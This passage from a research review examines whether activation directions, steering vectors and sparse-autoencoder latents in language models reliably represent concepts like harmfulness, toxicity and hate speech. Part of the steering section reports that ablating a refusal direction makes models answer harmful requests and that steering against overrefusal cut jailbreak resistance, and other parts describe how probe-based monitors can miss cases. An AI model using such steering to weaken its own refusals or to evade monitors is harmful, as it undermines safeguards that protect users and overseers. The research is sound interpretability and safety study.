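Braun and colleagues had no independent way to tell which of the seven directions was closest to the behaviour. The relation between a word and its opposite is easier to study, because people agree on the answers. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a good model continues with "dirty". A function vector summarises what the model has picked up from the examples. It is a sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Researchers choose the heads that do most to restore the right answer when their outputs are copied into a scrambled version of the prompt.

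Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, synonyms and past tense, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90 across the seven relations. The format therefore affected a vector's direction far more than the relation did, much as the rater mattered more than courtesy in Campbell and Fiske's classroom example.

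Opiełka and colleagues then built a second set, called concept vectors, from the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. These vectors grouped by relation, though they still differed somewhat by format. Some of their greater consistency was inevitable, because the heads were chosen for being consistent across formats. Steering the model with the vectors is a better test.

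The prompts for that test mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations. The larger Llama initially favoured a French answer to "salty". The table lists the words or symbols whose probability rose most when the researchers added each antonym vector, with the increases in percentage points.

| Antonym vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
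| Open-ended French | Fragments of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts also encoded a tendency to open a bracket, and the one from French prompts encoded a tendency to answer in French. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as the French ones did, so the French prompts seem to have added something like "answer in a foreign language".

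So the model has a fairly stable representation of antonyms, but selecting heads by their effect on the answer misses it. The two kinds of vector had no top-five heads in common in any of the four models. But the concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and they did almost nothing when the relation wasn't already present in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which ranks heads by a similar score, warns that a high score doesn't prove that a head is independent of format or that it has a causal role.

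It is unclear whether toxicity or harmfulness has an equally stable counterpart. The same search would be harder for these concepts because people disagree about which texts belong in the same category.

### One comparison group for many categories

Researchers who study several related categories often compare them all with the same ordinary texts. For example, they might extract directions for fraud, weapons and self-harm by comparing harmful questions in each category with the same thousand harmless ones. If the harmless questions are shorter than the harmful ones in every category, or come from a different source, every direction will partly reflect that difference.

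Let there be n categories, with directions (before scaling to length 1)

vᵢ = cᵢ + b

where cᵢ is specific to category i and b is whatever separates all the categories from the comparison group. Suppose the specific parts are perpendicular and of length 1, so that they have nothing in common, and that b has length β and is perpendicular to all of them. For two different categories,

vᵢ · vⱼ = cᵢ · cⱼ + cᵢ · b + b · cⱼ + b · b = β²

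Each direction has squared length 1 + β², so

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = β² / (1 + β²)

Researchers also ask how much of the whole set lies along a single line. They stack the directions in a matrix and compute its singular components, the first of which is the line through zero that captures the largest share of the total squared length, or energy. The calculation is uncentred if they don't subtract the average direction first. In this example, the table of dot products between all n directions has 1 + β² on the diagonal and β² everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue, which is the energy along the first line, is nβ² + 1. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 1, and the total is n(β² + 1). The first component's share is therefore

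(nβ² + 1) / (n(β² + 1))

With 55 categories, the number in one set of harmfulness probes, this gives:

| β | Cosine between any two directions | Energy in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 4.3 | 0.95 | 95% |

In the last row, the 55 directions look like a single direction with a little variation, even though their specific parts have nothing in common. The first component is almost exactly b, and its cosine with any one category's specific part is about 0.004.

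This can happen even when the comparison group is an ordinary category. Suppose it is one more category, with a vector a of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. Then vᵢ = cᵢ − a, β is 1, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5.

Leaving one category out doesn't expose the problem either, because b is in all 55 directions.

A set of similar directions is not necessarily an artefact, because the vector b could be harmfulness itself. That would also separate every harmful category from harmless texts, and the algebra would be the same. Researchers can test this by using harmless texts that match the harmful ones in source, length and style. Most of b should remain if it is harmfulness, but should disappear if it is the difference between two datasets.

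In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) extracted difference-in-means directions from the model Qwen3.6-27B for concepts in AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering with them. Each direction came from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it, and all concepts in the same genre used the same texts for the second set. The median cosine between directions in the same genre was 0.73. If the formula applied exactly, the shared part of each direction would be about 1.6 times as long as the specific part. Some of the shared part may come from similarities among the texts that contain the concepts, rather than from the shared texts without them.

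The specific parts of the directions were still usable. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction, then showed an AI judge eight of these texts and ten candidate concepts from the same genre. For the 334 concepts about ordinary text, the judge picked the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Two directions with a high cosine can therefore still carry different information, and merging them based on cosine alone would be a mistake.

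### Taking the common part out

Subtracting the average direction from each of the others, which is called centring, removes b completely:

vᵢ − v̄ = cᵢ − c̄

Contrasting each category with all the others, instead of with neutral texts, has the same result, because a category's average activation minus the average of the rest is a multiple of that category's average minus the overall average.

In the example, any two directions now have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), or about −0.02 for 55 categories, and the first component holds 1.9% of the energy. The same activations can therefore give the first component a share of 95% or 1.9%, depending on one line of the analysis.

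Centring would also have removed b if b had been real harmfulness. The n centred directions always sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1) for any data. A low average after centring is therefore not evidence that harms are separate. The pattern around the average can be informative, for instance whether fraud is closer to phishing than to self-harm. The same choice of comparison arises in studies of moral foundations, such as care and loyalty.

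Using the other categories as the comparison group can also add an unintended distinction to the direction. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that compares each emotion with the average of many others. Most of the other emotions are negative, so the direction for "calm" largely separates pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, rather than calm from anxiety. Changing the list of emotions also changes what the "calm" direction represents.

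### What matched pairs fix

One could argue that better data would solve these problems without giving up directions. If each text with the concept is paired with one that differs only in the concept, then pₖ⁺ equals pₖ⁻ for everything else, and the unwanted terms in the first formula vanish. Each concept also gets its own comparison group.

Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as compassion and cruelty. The writing model first produced a shared setup of characters and constraints, then wrote one story for each concept. The researchers extracted difference-in-means directions from three families of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

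The results support the reply. Directions computed from two separate halves of the stories had a median cosine of at least 0.994. Presenting the same stories in five different prompt formats gave average cosines between 0.90 and 0.98, far above the worst figures in Braun and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over the story itself, whereas Braun and colleagues read a single token at or just before the answer. The text around the story was also the same for both sides of each pair, so its effect cancelled out. The most stable pairs included comforting and tormenting, and physical violence and physical safety. The least stable were about how somebody writes or reasons, such as verbosity.

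The directions also worked outside the stories. The researchers searched chat logs and web pages for the passages with the strongest scores and asked an AI judge whether each one expressed the concept. In every model family, the judge confirmed at least 64 examples for at least 920 of the 1,036 pairs. This result would be hard to explain if the directions were merely artefacts of the stories. But as Scherbakov and colleagues caution, it doesn't show that each direction measures its own concept rather than a neighbouring one. For example, the direction for warmth and coldness and the one for empathy and indifference have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

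Stories with matched setups can still differ in their wording. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories in which somebody admits the error and in none of the others. To test how well words alone separate the two sides of each pair, Scherbakov and colleagues built a scorer from word and word-pair frequencies, without a language model. Its median AUROC across all the pairs was 0.986. AUROC is the probability that a random story from one side scores higher than a random story from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The scorer did worst on distinctions of value, with 0.834 for truthfulness and lying and 0.719 for egoism and altruism.

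They then tested whether the directions depended on these words. For ten pairs of concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", and extracted the direction again from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were lower, at 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a push towards utilitarian reasoning. When they replaced 60 other words instead, every cosine was 0.98 or higher.

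This is good evidence that most of these directions don't depend on a handful of words, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on wording in general. Sixty words are a small part of the vocabulary of 400 stories, and a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The method also needed the most data for the pairs whose two sides used the most similar words, which are the hardest to tell apart by vocabulary. Truthfulness and lying, and loyalty and betrayal, were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilise in every model.

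Matched pairs can't remove differences that come with the concept. A story in which somebody betrays a friend is usually less pleasant than one in which they stay loyal, and a betrayal rewritten to be as pleasant as loyalty would be a different kind of event. Across the 1,036 concept directions, the largest shared component accounted for 23 to 25% of the energy, and Scherbakov and colleagues interpret it as good against bad. To check this, they extracted a sentiment direction from one-star and five-star Amazon reviews and compared it with the average of all the concept directions, which closely tracks the shared component. The cosine between the two was about 0.3 in the middle layers.

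Researchers also have to choose what to contrast a toxic comment with. A polite comment, a neutral one and an equally angry one without the insult each give a different direction. Scherbakov and colleagues accept this and treat the pair, rather than the single concept, as what a direction represents. On that view, "toxic rather than polite" is a better label than "toxicity", which is incomplete.

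### What pooled data fixes

The other common remedy is to pool many sources, hoping their quirks cancel. If k sources each add a quirk of length s, and the quirks are perpendicular, the average keeps a quirk of length s/√k. Using ten genres would leave 32% of the original length, and using two models to write the texts would leave 71%. Each source has to supply both groups of texts in equal proportion. If the toxic comments come from five websites and the harmless ones from five others, the direction will still include any systematic difference between the two sets of websites.

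In the story data, pooling worked well for classification. Directions extracted without one language, genre or writing model still separated the two sides in the omitted stories, with median AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. However, directions extracted separately from the two writing models' stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87, even though each classified the other model's stories almost perfectly. Directions from small samples differed more. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions from different samples had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. A high classification score is therefore a poor guide to whether the direction would stay the same with other examples.

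Pooling examples from several sources can't remove an irrelevant pattern that all the sources share. Both writing models received the same instruction to contrast two concepts. If both tended to make cruel characters speak in short sentences, pooling their examples would not reduce the effect of sentence length on the "cruelty" direction. The same problem arises with human-labeled datasets when they all use similar labeling guidelines.

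## What steering does and does not show

The usual argument for labelling a direction v with a concept C is that adding v to a model's activations makes the model produce more of C, so v represents C. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that in earlier work on personas, researchers accepted a direction as valid if it predicted or steered the behaviour it was named after. The argument has some force because steering is an experiment, and a direction that changes the output must affect something in the later layers.

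### What a successful experiment establishes

Work by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B shows how to check that steering produces more of C. They extracted directions for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. An AI judge counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. Steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random vector of the same length raised it by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Success by the intended role's criteria also rose 24.7 points more than success by the other roles' criteria. When the judge guessed the role from the answer alone, it was right for 36.9% of steered answers and 17.0% of unsteered ones.

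This shows that the later layers respond to something in each vector, and that the response is specific to the role. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model.

Steering doesn't establish which part of the vector produces the effect. The researchers obtained all six directions by comparison with the same default prompt, so the directions could share a large component for the reasons given earlier. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length did lie along a single common line. Steering with only the role-specific remainder gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 22.8 for the whole vector and 4.4 for the common part. The two parts had different lengths, so the comparison is rough. A large part of some vectors therefore contributed little to the behaviour they were named after.

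### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is general. Let o be the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a small push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Now take a vector v₀ to which the logits don't respond, so that Jv₀ = 0. Vectors like this make up the null space of J. Adding one to v gives

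J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, which means that infinitely many vectors have the same effect and the output can't tell us which of them is "the" direction for the concept.

The vectors can point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the logits depend only on the first. Then (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect on the logits, although the cosine between them is −0.6.

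This matters most when people use a direction for monitoring after testing it by steering. A "toxicity" direction that mostly reflects a difference between two websites could still make a model's output more toxic if the website part has no effect on the later layers. As a monitor, it would mainly detect which website a comment came from.

In a real model the null space may contain only zero, because there are far more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so every direction could have at least a slight effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that only a few directions matter much, and report effective ranks (the number of directions that exceed a small threshold) of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. But they estimated these ranks from how activations vary across prompts, not from how the output responds to a change in the activation. J also differs from prompt to prompt,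 so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. It is safer to conclude that many vectors have approximately the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath then tested the idea on those two models with directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They extracted each direction v from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector to it, and used classifiers to score the steered texts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Chance alone would give about 0.11 with 100 independent prompts per condition, so the random vectors made hardly any detectable difference.

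They also compared v with the first principal component of the same activations, the line along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19.

Each of these results compares two steered conditions, which would also score about the same if steering had no effect in either. Similar scores are informative only if steering moved both well away from the unsteered model's scores, and Cohen's d between two steered conditions doesn't measure that.

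There is reason to doubt that the steering had much effect. An earlier version of the paper, which covered formality, politeness and humour and scored texts by their vocabulary, also tested the random vectors on their own. Their measured effect was 96% to 102% of the extracted direction's. A random vector shouldn't make text more formal, and in the experiments on occupations random vectors had almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that the extracted directions also had little effect. Weak steering would also explain the sentiment result more simply than a null space does, since a vector with a cosine of −0.54 to the sentiment direction should, if anything, make the text more negative.

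The test with random vectors has another weakness. Each random vector had length 1, but the formula for v doesn't fix v's length. If v has length 10, adding a random vector changes its direction by less than six degrees.

So the mathematical argument is stronger than the experiments. Better evidence comes from Braun and colleagues and from work on refusal. Braun and colleagues used seven prompt types and got quite different directions with similar average effects. The work on refusal also found that different directions can have the same effect. Successful steering narrows down the candidates for a concept's direction, but many remain.

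### Steering a model that doesn't rely on the direction

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the most careful tests of a steering direction's label. They studied valence, or how good or bad something is for whoever experiences it. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov had proposed that training language models on mazes recruits a "functional welfare axis", a direction that tracks how well things are going for the model. The label matters because it could influence whether people think a model deserves moral concern.

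In the test, a model makes 15 moves through a maze described in text. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. An unavoidable wind carries the model to one of them. In some games a message announces the destination three moves ahead, and each of these games has a twin without the message. In the main version, a receipt then states the change in score as a number or in a sentence, so the model ends up with the same information about the outcome in both twins. When Li and colleagues asked whether the score had gone up or down, every model answered correctly every time.

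They extracted a difference-in-means direction for good against bad outcomes from 100 mazes and tested it on 200 others. If it measures the valence of the outcome, it should work equally well however the receipt is worded and whether or not there was an announcement. Li and colleagues calculated the share of the signal that survives each change as

(AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

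Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve.

| Model | From numbers to sentences | From announced to unannounced, numeric receipt | From announced to unannounced, verbal receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

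The direction passes the test of convergent validity fairly well. It kept at least 0.87 of its signal when the receipt changed from a number to a sentence, although the reverse change kept only 0.37 to 0.88. (Gemma's 1.61 isn't as impressive as it looks, because its original AUROC was only 0.58, and small differences have a large effect on the ratio.)

The direction does much worse on discriminant validity, because an announcement affects the reading even when it no longer adds information about the outcome. But the ratios exaggerate the problem, because outcomes are easier to read in announced games. In Qwen3-4B, the direction from announced games had an AUROC of 0.83 in other announced games and 0.58 in unannounced ones, so it kept about a quarter of its signal above chance (0.5). A direction extracted from unannounced games reached only 0.67 in those games, so the announced-game direction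 kept about half of the signal available there. The same correction gives about half for Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, and all of it for Gemma.

A more direct experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues replayed announced games in Qwen3-4B and swapped the good and bad announcements, leaving everything else unchanged. One turn after the wind, the average gap between good and bad outcomes had disappeared. Swapping the sentence reporting where the model landed removed only 18% of the gap. But these games had no receipts and the landing report contained only coordinates, so this comparison favours the announcement.

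Li and colleagues also checked whether the direction was related to other variables as theory predicts (its nomological network). In three of the four original models, the gap between good and bad grew as the wind approached, as expected for a future reward, but in Gemma it shrank. Adding the direction barely improved predictions of how many points the rest of the game was worth.

The steering results would have looked convincing on their own. Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement shifts Qwen3-4B's activations along the direction, then added the same shift in unannounced games. This shift changed 3.8% of the moves, while eight random perpendicular directions changed at most 1% each. At six times the strength, it changed about 50% of the moves, compared with 3–4% for random directions.

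But a real bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, and a good one about 24%. Removing the direction barely reduced this influence. The model chose different moves after good and bad announcements 31.3% of the time without any intervention and 30.3% of the time with the direction removed. The removal was strong enough to change 8.2% of individual moves. As with Srivastav's language direction in the middle layers, the model responds to steering along this direction but doesn't rely much on it.

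The model could have recovered the announcement from earlier tokens, because Li and colleagues intervened only at the token where it chooses a move, and in only one layer, or three in a follow-up. The model's reliance on the direction can also change with training, although the evidence for this comes from one training run. After they trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, removing the direction in three layers reduced the difference between good and bad announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before. The direction's contribution to predicting future points rose from about 3% of the explained variation to between 30% and 38%. It had become more like a measure of value, but it still depended on the announcement.

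Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but doesn't simply measure the valence of an outcome. A defender of the label could reply that expectation is part of valence, since an expected loss may feel different from a sudden one. That theory is reasonable and compatible with the results, but it predicts a different pattern of readings, which its supporters would have to specify before running the test. Researchers could test a harmfulness direction similarly, by giving a model the same dangerous instructions with and without an earlier warning about them.

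### A stable direction that barely steers

Failure to steer is weak evidence against a label. The occupation directions in Llama-3.1-8B are a good example, since they passed almost the same tests as those in Qwen. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each direction 30 times, and at an ordinary level of randomness the average cosine between repeats was between 0.91 and 0.95 in Llama, depending on the role. They also compared directions from questions within an occupation's field with directions from unrelated questions. For the same occupation the cosine averaged 0.77, compared with 0.55 for different occupations. (The cashier was an exception, because its directions from unrelated questions often resembled another role's.)

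Steering Llama with these directions nevertheless raised the success rate by at most 7.0 points, and only when the model always chose its most probable next token. A further search found that none of 103 combinations of layer and strength raised Llama's average score for staying in role above the unsteered model's, while 37 of 70 combinations did so on Qwen.

The researchers then built a French direction by the same method. It made Qwen write coherent French but failed on Llama at every strength, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to occupations. They didn't establish the cause. They note that others have steered the same Llama model by contrasting prompts for a trait with prompts against it, so a different method might work.

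*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes one general way this can happen. A model can represent a concept while the difference-in-means direction for it doesn't line up with the weights that turn activations into next-token scores. Adding the direction then has little effect, even though a more flexible probe can still detect the concept.

According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), steering success varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and earlier analyses often found that it depended more on the dataset than on the model. The occupation directions don't fit that pattern, because the same questions and procedure largely failed on Llama but worked on the other model. A researcher who kept only directions that steer well would have discarded Llama's, despite good evidence that they carry information about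 occupations.

### Side effects on related behaviour

Even when a direction changes the intended behaviour, it may change others too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with 18 datasets, five steering methods and three main models. They steered the models to refuse less, to give fewer false answers or to show less bias, then tested everything else. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

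√( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

where y and y′ are the scores on each of the n other datasets before and after steering. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also means that one large change can dominate. If one of 16 scores changes by 40 percentage points and the rest don't move, entanglement is 10%.

Steering had its largest side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong a conversation, where scores fell by up to 76%. Removing the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and it also worsened moral judgements by up to 26%. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%, so the side effects weren't simply the result of general damage to the models.

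A side effect of steering doesn't prove that the direction's label is wrong. If a model refuses less because it has become more agreeable, we would expect it to flatter more too. Other results are harder to explain this way. Steering against false answers moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right in some models and 28% to the left in others, and the concept of a false answer doesn't explain why the shift would go in both directions. Siu and colleagues suggest that models represent many concepts in overlapping directions, but their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

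The results for bias are more direct evidence on whether bias is one thing. Siu and colleagues used one dataset of questions that invite stereotyped answers and another that asks the model to agree or disagree with toxic statements about social groups. In one setting on Qwen-2.5-7B, steering that improved the answers about stereotypes could make the model worse on the toxic statements. If a single quantity called "bias" controlled both, steering should have improved both or worsened both.

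Vectors that look equivalent on the target behaviour can also differ in their side effects. On Llama, two methods made answers to factual questions about 50% more accurate, but one reduced contradictions of a text the model had just read, while the other increased them. The methods add their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors alone may not explain the difference. Still, testing more behaviours is a partial remedy for non-identifiability, because two vectors are equivalent only if they have the same effect on every behaviour.

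Standard checks can miss serious side effects of steering. Goyal and Daumé found this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* when they tried to correct overrefusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They included refusals of harmful requests in the contrast set to protect that behaviour. They then tested whether the steered model kept its general abilities, whether it still refused harmful requests, and whether it still did so after a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives their results for difference-in-means, with 1 as the best score in every column.

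| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering reduced safety against jailbreaks in all four models. Safety also fell with the four other steering methods that Goyal and Daumé tried. The first two columns don't show this drop. In them, steering mostly reduced overrefusal and left proper refusal alone. General knowledge and mathematics scores also barely changed.

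They attribute this to the jailbreak moving a harmful request's activation towards those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model comply with harmless requests then makes it comply with the disguised harmful one too. If so, the direction increases compliance with requests whose activations fall in a region that usually contains harmless ones, rather than isolating "overrefusal". The difference is only visible when a harmful request ends up in that region.

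One of the methods was designed to prevent this. It uses separate directions for mistaken and justified refusal, subtracts the part of the first that lies along the second, and removes only what remains. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. A change along one direction can therefore affect the behaviour linked to another, even when the two are perpendicular.

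## Whether sparse autoencoders find features for broad concepts

Researchers derived most of the directions discussed so far from examples they chose. A sparse autoencoder needs no contrast set because it learns its dictionary from ordinary, unlabeled text. If one of its latents responds to hate speech, that seems to be evidence that the category comes from the model rather than from a researcher's dataset.

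Researchers still have to choose how many latents the dictionary has and how heavily training penalises active ones, and both settings affect which concepts get a latent of their own. They then have to name the latents. To find a hate speech latent among tens of thousands, they have to search the names or go back to using a contrast set of hateful and harmless texts.

### Splitting and absorption

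When researchers train a bigger dictionary on the same model, a broad latent often divides into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't activate wherever a more specific latent is active. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates splitting with a "mathematics" latent that divides into algebra, geometry and so on, and absorption with a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" or "small".

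An invented example shows why the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose every hateful text adds a vector g to the activation, and hate aimed at a religion also adds a vector r. The two vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1. Dictionary A has one latent for g and one for r. Dictionary B also has a latent for g, but its second latent points along g + r. The table shows how strongly the two latents in each dictionary must be active to reconstruct the activation perfectly.

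| Text | Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate not aimed at a religion | g | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Hate aimed at a religion | g + r | 1 and 1 (total 2) | 0 and 1.41 (total 1.41) |

Dictionary B reconstructs the activations equally well with fewer active latents and less total strength, so training favours it. The SAE can keep the general latent inactive on religious hate by computing its strength from g − r instead of g, since (g − r) · (g + r) = 1 − 1 = 0. Jin and colleagues prove that training favours this kind of dictionary for any such pair of latents, whether it penalises total strength or allows only a fixed number of active latents (the TopK method).

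If 30 of 100 hateful posts are aimed at a religion, a monitor based on the general latent in dictionary B will miss all 30. A reader couldn't tell this from the latent's name, "hate speech", because it fits the texts that activate the latent most, all of which are hateful. If the dictionary also gains latents for hate aimed at ethnic groups, disabled people and every other target, the concept will be fully split among the specific latents and no hateful post will activate the general one.

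The model is the same in both cases. Both kinds of text score 1 on g, so a simple projection would catch the posts that the latent misses. Splitting can happen even when all hateful texts share a component, so it is not evidence that the model represents hate speech as many separate things. A single broad latent in a small dictionary is equally weak evidence of a shared component, because merging racist and sexist insults can save an entry if they often appear in the same posts.

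*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured these effects using the first letters of words, where the right answer is obvious. It trained probes that could use only a few latents, and counted a letter as split if allowing one more latent made the probe much more accurate. In a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, L was split and N was not. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The same test for hate speech would need labelled posts, so its result would depend on how the labellers defined hate speech.

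### Dictionaries that disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. The paper defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be split further.

The researchers first moved latents from larger SAEs for the small model GPT-2 into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. They found that smaller SAEs are incomplete. For example, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

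The latents in larger dictionaries can often be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary, and it split the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, an AI model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers again attribute this to the sparsity penalty. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might use nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", so that only one latent has to be active instead of two. A "racist threat" latent could arise in the same way.

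The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so its parts don't add up to the whole latent. It also had its own sparsity constraint, so the parts may be composites too.

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same texts in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the direction it adds and for the weights that activate it. By this measure, 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart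 in any of the others.

This is poor reliability by the psychologists' standard, though the overlap depends on the settings. Longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of latent activations, was more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of that type had found over 90% of latents shared between runs in GPT-2. An AI model could accurately describe many of the latents without counterparts, so they weren't all noise. A team that looks for a hate speech latent and doesn't find one has therefore learned little about the model, because another run might have produced one.

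### Attempts at a more stable dictionary

To fix this, Jin and colleagues penalise latents across a batch of texts instead of one text at a time. For each latent, they square its strength on each text, add the squares and take the square root. For the 100 hateful posts in the example, adding the results across latents gives √100 + √30 = 15.5 for dictionary A and √70 + √60 = 16.1 for dictionary B, so the penalty now favours A. The method applies this penalty only to the extent that two latents have similar directions, so it doesn't affect unrelated latents.

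In SAEs with 65,536 latents for the model Gemma-2-2B, this penalty reduced splitting and absorption more than any other method that reconstructed the activations equally well. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduced both problems further but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that the penalty can suppress distinct latents whose directions are moderately similar. This is a drawback for studying broad concepts. For example, a researcher might use an SAE to learn whether racist and sexist hate are fragments of one concept or two related concepts, and the penalty makes one of those answers more likely.

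Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about ordinary SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They proved that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and the features occur in enough combinations, then only one efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly. Smaller dictionaries should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary has room for both the general feature and the specific ones.

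The researchers tested this on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some broad latents returned in larger dictionaries. The best latent for the initial letter A was active on 96% of the inputs starting with "ab" in a dictionary of 512, 24% in a dictionary of 2,048, and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the researchers let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that too strict a sparsity setting caused it.

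These results contradict Paulo and Belrose less directly than they seem to. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes rather than different random starts, and their 70% figure is based only on whether the directions match. They also haven't yet tested the theory on the activations inside a text-generating model. Their hierarchies (spelling, geography and species) all have a well-defined top level. A larger dictionary can bring back a general hate speech latent only if the model has a general hate speech feature.

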